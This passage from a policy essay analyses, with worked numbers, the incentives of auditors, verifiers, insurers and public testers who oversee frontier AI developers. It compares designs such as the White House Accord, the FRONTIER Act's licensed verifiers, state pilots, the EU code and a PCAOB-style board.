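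Developers can make threats as well as offers. If reporting a fault would cost the auditor $2 million in future work, then with *k* at 0.5 her reward and expected penalty must total $7 million instead of $5 million, which raises the necessary *b* from 20% to 30%. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study this kind of retaliation. If a regulator investigates only after complaints, anyone it investigates can tell that somebody complained. The regulator can protect that person by sometimes investigating without a complaint and by not visibly acting on every complaint.

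### Who runs the back-checks?

All of these schemes rely on somebody to run the back-checks, plant the faults or collect the penalties, and a developer could try to buy that person's silence too. Leonid Hurwicz discussed this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it pointless to put wives under guard because nobody could trust the guards. A character in Plato's *Republic*, by contrast, says it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

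If one body rechecks 20 of every 100 audits, a second can recheck four of those 20, a third about one of those four, and so on. Even if this series never ended, it would add at most 25% to the cost of the audits, assuming each check costs as much as an audit.

The difficulty arises if the last body in the series would sell its silence and nobody checks it, because the body below it then has no reason to fear exposure. In the first example, a $1 million reward doesn't outweigh a $5 million side payment when *b* is zero, so that body will sell its silence too. The same reasoning applies to each body below it, down to the auditor.

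Hurwicz thought this outcome was possible but not inevitable. Some rules can be enforced without a guard. For example, a car park exit can be built to slash the tyres of any car that drives through it the wrong way. Similarly, an AI developer's systems could keep an uneditable record of test results, though someone would still have to read it.

Hurwicz also thought that some people, whom he called "intervenors", have ethics that rule out corruption and the power to stop it in others. He considered them rare, and thought that well-run societies try to appoint them as judges and rulers.

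Hurwicz argued that self-interest could also be enough to make overseers act against corruption. He described an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Senior judicial officials eventually organised a sting and prosecuted them. Hurwicz thought the officials probably acted out of self-interest, because the arrests helped their careers and protected them from blame. Voters can also act as a check if they remove officials who tolerate corruption.

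Guards can also watch each other in a circle. In Hurwicz's example, one guard watches a treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first watches the third. No guard is last, so the argument about the end of the series doesn't apply. But Hurwicz assumes that watching makes people honest. Being watched gives the guards a reason to behave only if they expect each other to be strict. In *Fundamental theory of institutions*, a lecture in Hurwicz's honour, Myerson (2009) proposes a theory of enforcement that allows for the effects of such shared expectations.

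So oversight doesn't strictly need a disinterested actor, but somebody at the end of the chain of oversight has to gain more from exposing a fault than from hiding it, whether because of conscience, ambition or an election. Relying on one powerful person to be honest also assumes much less than relying on every auditor to be.

Voters seem the least promising of these for AI. They can punish a government after a disaster, but beforehand they know little more about a model's faults than developers and overseers choose to publish, which may be nothing if the tests are classified.

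### Where the theory fits AI badly

Self-interested auditors are most likely to report honestly when a second inspector can easily confirm a fault, the developer's possible gain is modest, and the auditor can afford the penalty. AI audits may meet none of these conditions.

If a back-checker recognises a concealed fault only half the time, the licensing body has to back-check 40% of audits to achieve a *b* of 20%. If she recognises one in five, it has to back-check every audit, and if she recognises fewer, it can't reach 20%. Brundage and colleagues describe a level of auditing at which auditors assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. A second team that made the same assumption could easily miss what the first team had agreed to hide. Their highest level is supposed to withstand determined cheating, but they acknowledge that the auditing literature doesn't clearly define such "very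 high assurance".

Back-checkers can also accuse honest auditors by mistake. Suppose they back-check 20% of audits and wrongly conclude in 5% of those that the auditor concealed something. An honest auditor then has a 1% chance of paying $20 million, an average cost of $200,000 per audit. She could raise her fees or leave the profession, but she could also protect herself by reporting every doubtful result as a fault. A heavy penalty for leniency can therefore cause false alarms even if nobody pays auditors for finding faults.

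The developer could gain far more than $10 million by hiding a fault. If delaying an important model would cost it $1 billion, then a $1 million reward and a $20 million penalty are enough only if *k* is below 2.1%, even if a back-check is certain to expose the auditor. This may overstate the danger, because the developer would struggle to pass anyone $21 million unnoticed. When *G* is very large, the limit on side payments is probably how much the developer can hide, not how much it is willing to spend.

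Catastrophes are also too rare to show which auditors were lenient. In Tirole's model, the principal can get more out of a supervisor if the principal eventually sees a result that depends on the quality of the work. In AI that result may take years to appear, and the audit firm might no longer exist by then. Almost all of *b* therefore has to come from deliberate checks.

The $20 million penalty may be unrealistic too. An audit firm with only $2 million can't pay more than that, so with *k* at 0.5 the left side of the condition can't exceed $3 million, however often anyone checks. If *k* falls to 0.2, a *b* of 50% is enough to meet the condition, and at 0.1 the condition holds without back-checks. For small auditors, limiting what developers can offer therefore achieves more than threatening large fines.

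The threat of losing a licence could make up for some of the missing assets. If a licence will bring the firm $5 million in future profits, the most it can lose rises to $7 million, and the necessary *b* falls from 50% to about 14% when *k* is 0.2. But the firm must believe that the licensing body would revoke the licence. If only three firms can audit frontier models, they will know that the body may hesitate to close one.

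## Which oversight designs hold up if overseers are self-interested?

If a licensing body hesitates to close one of only three auditors, the auditors have little reason to fear it, whatever powers the law gives it. Five questions help to find weaknesses like this in any design for oversight:

1. Who chooses the overseer?
2. Who pays it?
3. Who checks its work?
4. What does it lose by being wrong?
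5. Do missed dangers and false alarms both cost it something?

We can answer these questions without knowing anything about the overseers' characters. Overseers have to face consequences for both missed dangers and false alarms. If they face consequences only for missed dangers, they will report every doubt, and if only for false alarms, they will keep their doubts to themselves.

### What the White House Accord leaves open

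Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them.

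The accord contains almost nothing about who chooses and pays the auditor. According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". This lets companies pay their own auditors, the arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She is right about the gap, although she runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business from stricter rules on who may do them.

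The timetable makes this worse. According to Stan, the companies must hire their auditors by 31 December, but their minimum standards for safety controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, and the audits have no deadline. An auditor could therefore agree on a fee and a scope before anyone knows what she will be checking. If she then helps write the standards, she will be judging her own work, one of the conflicts Desai warns about.

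Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". An auditor who missed a serious flaw would lose only her reputation among the people who found out.

The board committee is the most promising part. In the United States, a listed company's independent directors have to hire and pay its financial auditor, so that executives can't dismiss an auditor who annoys them. The AI companies could give their new committees the same job at almost no cost. This arrangement would protect auditors from an executive who wants to launch on time, but less well from shareholders, who also lose money when a launch is delayed.

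### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is much more detailed. It would create two kinds of outside overseer. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need an IVO to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were good enough.

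The bill sets stricter financial rules for the yearly auditor than for the IVO. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The IVO provisions don't specify who pays the IVO. They leave the rules on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would have 180 days to write them. But the developer has to "retain" its IVO, and AI Frontiers expects developers to choose and pay their verifiers under this bill and similar schemes. The IVO provisions don't stop a developer from replacing an IVO that has written a harsh report.

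In other ways the bill guards against self-interest quite well. An IVO would have to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes to the final version before officials saw it. The report would have to describe any limits on the IVO's access, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days. The Under Secretary could also back-check an IVO's findings by ordering a new assessment to reproduce them. However, the bill sets no minimum number of back-checks and doesn't require a different IVO to do them.

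An applicant for a licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry, but not of the government. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, who can revoke the licence. An administration that disliked one developer could therefore pressure that developer's IVO, much as the government's own testers may feel pressure from the White House.

An IVO that missed a danger would risk little beyond its licence. If a model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. The case for this immunity is reasonable. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that open-ended liability discourages evaluators from entering the field, and a small firm couldn't pay for a billion-dollar disaster anyway.

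The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. How well this rule works depends on how often unreported problems lead to revocation. Suppose a licence is worth $5 million in future profits and an IVO suspects a weakness in a model. If the weakness is real and the IVO doesn't report it, the IVO has a one in five chance of losing the licence, for an average loss of $1 million. Reporting the weakness brings a 10% chance of losing a $4 million contract, for an average loss of $400,000. An IVO that cared only about money would report the weakness if it thought the weakness was more than 40% likely to be real. If omissions led to revocation only one time in 50, the average loss from omitting a real weakness would be $100,000, and the IVO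 wouldn't report even a weakness it was sure of.

If the government assigns the IVO, the IVO can't lose the contract by reporting a weakness. It would then report every suspicion, however slight, because the bill sets no penalty for false alarms. Taking the choice away from developers can therefore lead IVOs to overstate risks instead of understating them, unless somebody also checks for exaggeration.

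The bill went to House committees in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse, so the states may test IVOs first.

### Connecticut, California and the European Union

Connecticut passed an AI law in May 2026 that includes a pilot scheme for independent verification organizations (IVOs). The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs to check whether companies comply with state laws on AI and data privacy, and a policy institute will evaluate the scheme, according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). AI Frontiers reports that an IVO's certificate would help a company in court but not fully protect it, and that companies would typically choose and pay the IVO.

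A company gets this legal benefit only if it passes, so it is much like a driver who needs an emissions certificate. Limiting the scheme to five verifiers won't prevent companies from shopping around, since in Chile the arrival of a second inspection firm was enough to start the cheating. But the policy institute could recheck a random sample of certificates to estimate how often AI verifiers are lenient when the client pays, which nobody knows yet.

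California's SB 813 originally offered a larger reward. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the March 2025 version would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model certified by a private body that the attorney general had designated. If a developer faced a 1% chance each year of having to pay $2 billion in damages, the certificate would be worth $20 million a year to it. A verifier known for easy passes could charge much of that as an ordinary fee.

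California's SB 813 passed after changes and became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), although AI Frontiers reports that it failed. Under a version that a State Assembly committee considered earlier that year, a state agency would designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) with demonstrated expertise to check AI systems against state law or an advanced safety standard. A verifier with that expertise can still depend on its client.

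The European Union's code of practice uses independent outside evaluators instead of licensed verifiers. A developer that signs the code agrees to have them test its riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already known to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. A developer could offer such a low fee or such awkward terms that no suitable evaluator applied, although it would have to explain itself to the AI Office, which can now fine developers. The code sets no penalty for an evaluator whose assessment is wrong.

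The code's rules for models already on the market hold up better if overseers are self-interested. Signatories agree to give some outside evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them for publishing what they find. These evaluators don't risk losing a fee, but the developer decides which of them to admit.

### Why some people want verifiers to compete

The law professor Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets safety goals and licenses private regulators, and developers must buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball, who worries that a state AI agency would serve its own interests, supports a version he calls "private governance". Fathom turned that version into model legislation.

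They argue, according to AI Frontiers' summary, that legislators and agencies understand AI less well than the companies that build it, and that fixed rules soon become outdated. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to improve their methods. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* defends the bill on similar grounds, adding that industry specialists have more capacity than the government. Behavioral symmetry also lends some support to private verification, because a single state tester has no rival to expose its mistakes.

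But verifiers who compete for clients will improve whatever the clients want, and the garages in New York and Chile competed on leniency. Supporters reply that the government can hold verifiers to account for results. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, wants a market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". That would work well for frequent harms such as fraud, where a year's figures could show which verifier's clients caused the most harm. But the FRONTIER Act is about disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. There may be none for years, and until one happens, a careless verifier's record will look as good as a careful one's.

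Some of the idea's supporters have interests of their own, though this doesn't make the argument wrong. Fathom exists partly to promote IVOs, and audit firms would gain customers required by law to buy their services. Hadfield developed regulatory markets with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would choose a regulator.

Fathom has also acknowledged the field's weaknesses. In its interviews, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN said there would always be a perception of lost impartiality "when it's a pay-for-play business". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, said it was "nearly impossible" at present to be a purely independent evaluator. She also said she works with the client in every project to define what counts as good, so the client often helps set the evaluation criteria as well as choosing the evaluator.

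Verifiers could compete even if developers didn't choose them. Those whose findings held up best in back-checks could be assigned a larger share of audits. Verifiers would still have a reason to develop better methods, but no reason to seek a reputation for easy passes.

### Assigned auditors and a common fund

Under this design, every developer pays a formula-based fee into a fund, which assigns and pays the auditors. It is the best design on the questions of who chooses auditors and who pays them, and Gujarat's regulator tested something very similar. A developer can't use the next contract to reward or punish an auditor, though it could still offer her a job.

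The best objection is that the fund might send the wrong auditor. Measuring soot is a standard task, but someone excellent at testing for biological risks may know little about network security. Suppose three of five licensed auditors would each find 60% of a model's serious flaws and the other two would each find 20%. An auditor drawn by lot would find 44% on average. If developers could choose, those that want a thorough audit would pick one of the better auditors, and those that want an easy audit would pick one of the weaker ones. Free choice would therefore find more flaws than the lottery only if more than 60% of developers want a thorough audit.

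The fund could avoid much of this problem by drawing lots only among auditors with the right skills, but this is harder in a field with only a few hundred experts. If there were 300, and the rules excluded 100 who own shares in a developer and 50 more who recently worked for one, 150 would be left. That is 25 for each of six developers, including any second team for back-checks. The rules could keep more auditors by excluding them only from auditing a company they have a stake in. But an auditor with shares in one developer may also gain by being harsh to its rivals.

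Whoever sets the fee would also have a lot of power. Developers that can't choose their auditors can still lobby together to keep the fee low, and underpaid auditors may skip tests even if the fund assigned them to developers fairly.

### An inspector for the auditors

After Enron, Congress still let companies choose and pay their auditors but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors' work. The board examines a selection of audits at the largest firms every year and can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. Fees on companies and brokers fund the board, and the SEC appoints its members.

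Inspection seems to have helped. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after the board began inspecting the companies' auditors, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, comparing those the board could inspect with those in countries that did not let its inspectors in. The auditors the board could inspect issued more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation, which suggests that these auditors were not simply being over-cautious.

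Even so, in 2024 the board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39% of the audits examined. The inspectors choose some audits because they look risky, so the overall rate is probably lower.

Some of the board's own staff also acted out of self-interest. The accounting firm KPMG hired some of the board's inspectors, and a board employee who wanted a job there leaked it a list of the audits the board was about to inspect. KPMG staff then reviewed those files again. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on staff exams. A back-check doesn't deter auditors who know in advance which work will be checked, and that would be hard to keep secret in a field as small as AI auditing.

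The strongest objection to an AI version is political. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. The provision didn't pass the Senate, but the SEC's chairman asked the head of the board to resign, and the SEC cut the board's 2026 budget by about 9%. A board for AI auditors would probably have less political support than the PCAOB, at least until there was a scandal on Enron's scale.

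Rechecking 25% of assessments would be cheap, though. If six developers were each assessed every six months, there would be 12 assessments a year, and the board would need to recheck only three. But it would need inspectors as skilled as the auditors and would have to hire them from the same small pool.

### Insurers with their own money at risk

AI Frontiers favors requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the claims, and one that exaggerates it charges too much and loses the customer to a rival. Insurance is therefore the design that best discourages both mistakes, because insurers, unlike the FRONTIER Act's IVOs, lose money whichever way they err.

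Insurers may also care about harms that the customer would ignore. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a homeowner who makes her house fire-resistant. She gets no credit for protecting the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street gains when fires don't spread.

However, an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a model does $100 billion of damage, and a safety check costing $50 million would halve that chance. The check prevents $500 million of expected damage. But if the policy pays out at most $2 billion, the check saves the insurer only $10 million on average, so the insurer has no reason to insist on it. A law that makes developers buy cover doesn't change this unless the required cover is very large.

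AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising more money through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money that is held in safe assets, collect regular payments from the developer, and lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. On the figures above, $10 billion of these bonds would be just enough for investors to break even on the check. Someone also has to decide whether the defined disaster has occurred, and both investors and victims would have a large stake in that decision.

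Insurers also have very little data on rare disasters. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that they can't check whether customers have the controls they claim to have. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still had no way to verify customers' security. Some insurers would rather not cover AI at all. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

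An insurer's employees have their own incentives too. If the yearly chance of disaster is 1%, there is a 90% chance of no disaster in ten years. A manager who sold cover too cheaply and asked few questions could collect bonuses for a decade and retire before the company paid a claim.

Trout (2024) proposes that the government run the insurance itself. Developers above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run, based mainly on the computing power it used after allowing for more efficient algorithms. This formula leaves little room for side payments, because nobody has to judge whether a model is safe. For the same reason, a fee based only on computing power doesn't reward developers for better safeguards. If officials adjusted it for the quality of the safeguards, developers would again have something to bargain over.

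### A testing body that works for the legislature

Most proposals for government testing put it in the executive branch. For example, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want mandatory tests inside the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A body that answered to Congress would have more reason than an executive agency would to check whether a model favoured the president, and the White House couldn't order it to stop publishing its results.

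The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, is a model for this. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and the president can't dismiss her. The FRONTIER Act would have the GAO report each year on how many IVOs there are and whether they have enough capacity and are independent of the industry. That is a useful check on the system, but the GAO wouldn't test AI models itself.

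Congress can still defund a body that works for it. In 1972 it set up the Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on technology. After Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 election, they ended the office's funding, partly to save money and partly because many of them thought it was biased. AI companies could also use campaign donations to influence the legislators who set a testing body's budget.

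Lack of skill is as great a problem for any public tester. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a plan to make CAISI test frontier models before release. Under the plan, CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. The requirement would therefore constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to test models on time. A politician who wanted weak oversight could get it by keeping CAISI's budget small, without interfering with its findings.

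### Several overseers, and contracts that anyone can read

Whoever pays an overseer has interests, so another approach is to use several overseers who are paid by different parties. For example, an insurer, government testers in two countries, and an auditor paid from a fund might all check the same developer. If each of three overseers has a 30% chance of keeping quiet about a serious flaw, and their reasons are unrelated, all three will keep quiet only 2.7% of the time.

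But the overseers' reasons for keeping quiet may well be related. Suppose that in 20% of cases one pressure, such as fear of losing access to the developer's models, silences all three, and that in the remaining cases each independently has a 12.5% chance of keeping quiet. Each overseer still keeps quiet 30% of the time, but now all three are silent in about 20% of cases. Adding a fourth overseer from the same professional circle would barely help.

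Having several overseers also produces more false alarms. If three overseers each wrongly object to 5% of safe models, their errors are independent, and any one of them can block a release, they will block about 14% of safe models. It may be better to let them all publish their findings but give only one the power to block. The FRONTIER Act would make even this harder in the United States. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for third-party audits of catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). One set of rules would be simpler for developers, but whoever influenced the federal licensing body would then influence most of the system.

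Publishing the overseers' contracts and findings would make all these designs easier to judge. Readers could see who chose the auditor, what she earned, and what she agreed not to examine. An audit's scope matters a good deal. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) notes that a 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to cover too little to have changed employers' behavior much.

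The most useful thing for AI developers to disclose might be that an auditor's contract has ended. When a listed American company changes its financial auditor, it has to announce the change within four business days and describe any recent disagreements, and the departing auditor has to state whether that description is accurate. A similar rule for AI auditors would still let a developer dismiss a strict auditor, but the public would learn of the dismissal and any recent disagreements.

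Publishing a detailed report could help attackers, and if developers are allowed to remove sensitive passages, they can also remove embarrassing ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could read the full report and decide whether a redaction went too far. Publicity can also tempt evaluators to exaggerate, and it doesn't remove unconscious bias.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Who chooses the overseer? | Who pays? | Who checks its work? | What does it lose by being wrong? | Do both mistakes cost it? |
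|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Developer | Developer | Board committee | Reputation | No rule on either |
| FRONTIER Act's IVOs | Developer, from a licensed list | Probably the developer | Under Secretary | Licence | Missed dangers only |
| Connecticut's pilot | Company, from up to five | Probably the company | State department | Unclear | Unclear |
| California's SB 813 (2025 version) | Developer, from designated bodies | Probably the developer | Attorney general | Designation | Unclear |
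| EU code of practice | Developer | No rule | AI Office | Reputation | No rule on either |
| Assigned auditors | Fund, by lot | All developers, through the fund | Back-checkers | Future work | Yes, if back-checks look for both |
| Board like the PCAOB | Developer | Developer | The board | Fines, right to audit | Mainly missed problems |
| Mandatory insurance | Developer | Developer, through premiums | Insurance regulators | Its own money | Yes, up to the policy limit |
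| Legislature's testing body | Legislature | Taxpayers | Legislators, the press | Budget | Depends on politics |
| Several overseers | Different people | Different sources | One another | Reputation, if another finds more | Yes, if they publish |

In all current arrangements, the developer chooses its own overseer. Designs that remove this choice provide little penalty by themselves. Insurance would add one, although the developer still chooses the insurer. To combine the two, a fund could assign the auditors, and insurers could use the auditors' reports to set premiums. Insurers would then have a reason to complain about an auditor whose reports kept misleading them.

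False alarms are the hardest mistake to penalise, because a danger that hasn't appeared yet may still be real. Requiring overseers to give numbers helps. If an auditor reports that a safeguard fails in 6% of attempts, a second team can measure how far that figure is too high or too low, whereas nobody can show that a report of "significant weaknesses" is exaggerated. Gujarat's accuracy bonus worked this way.
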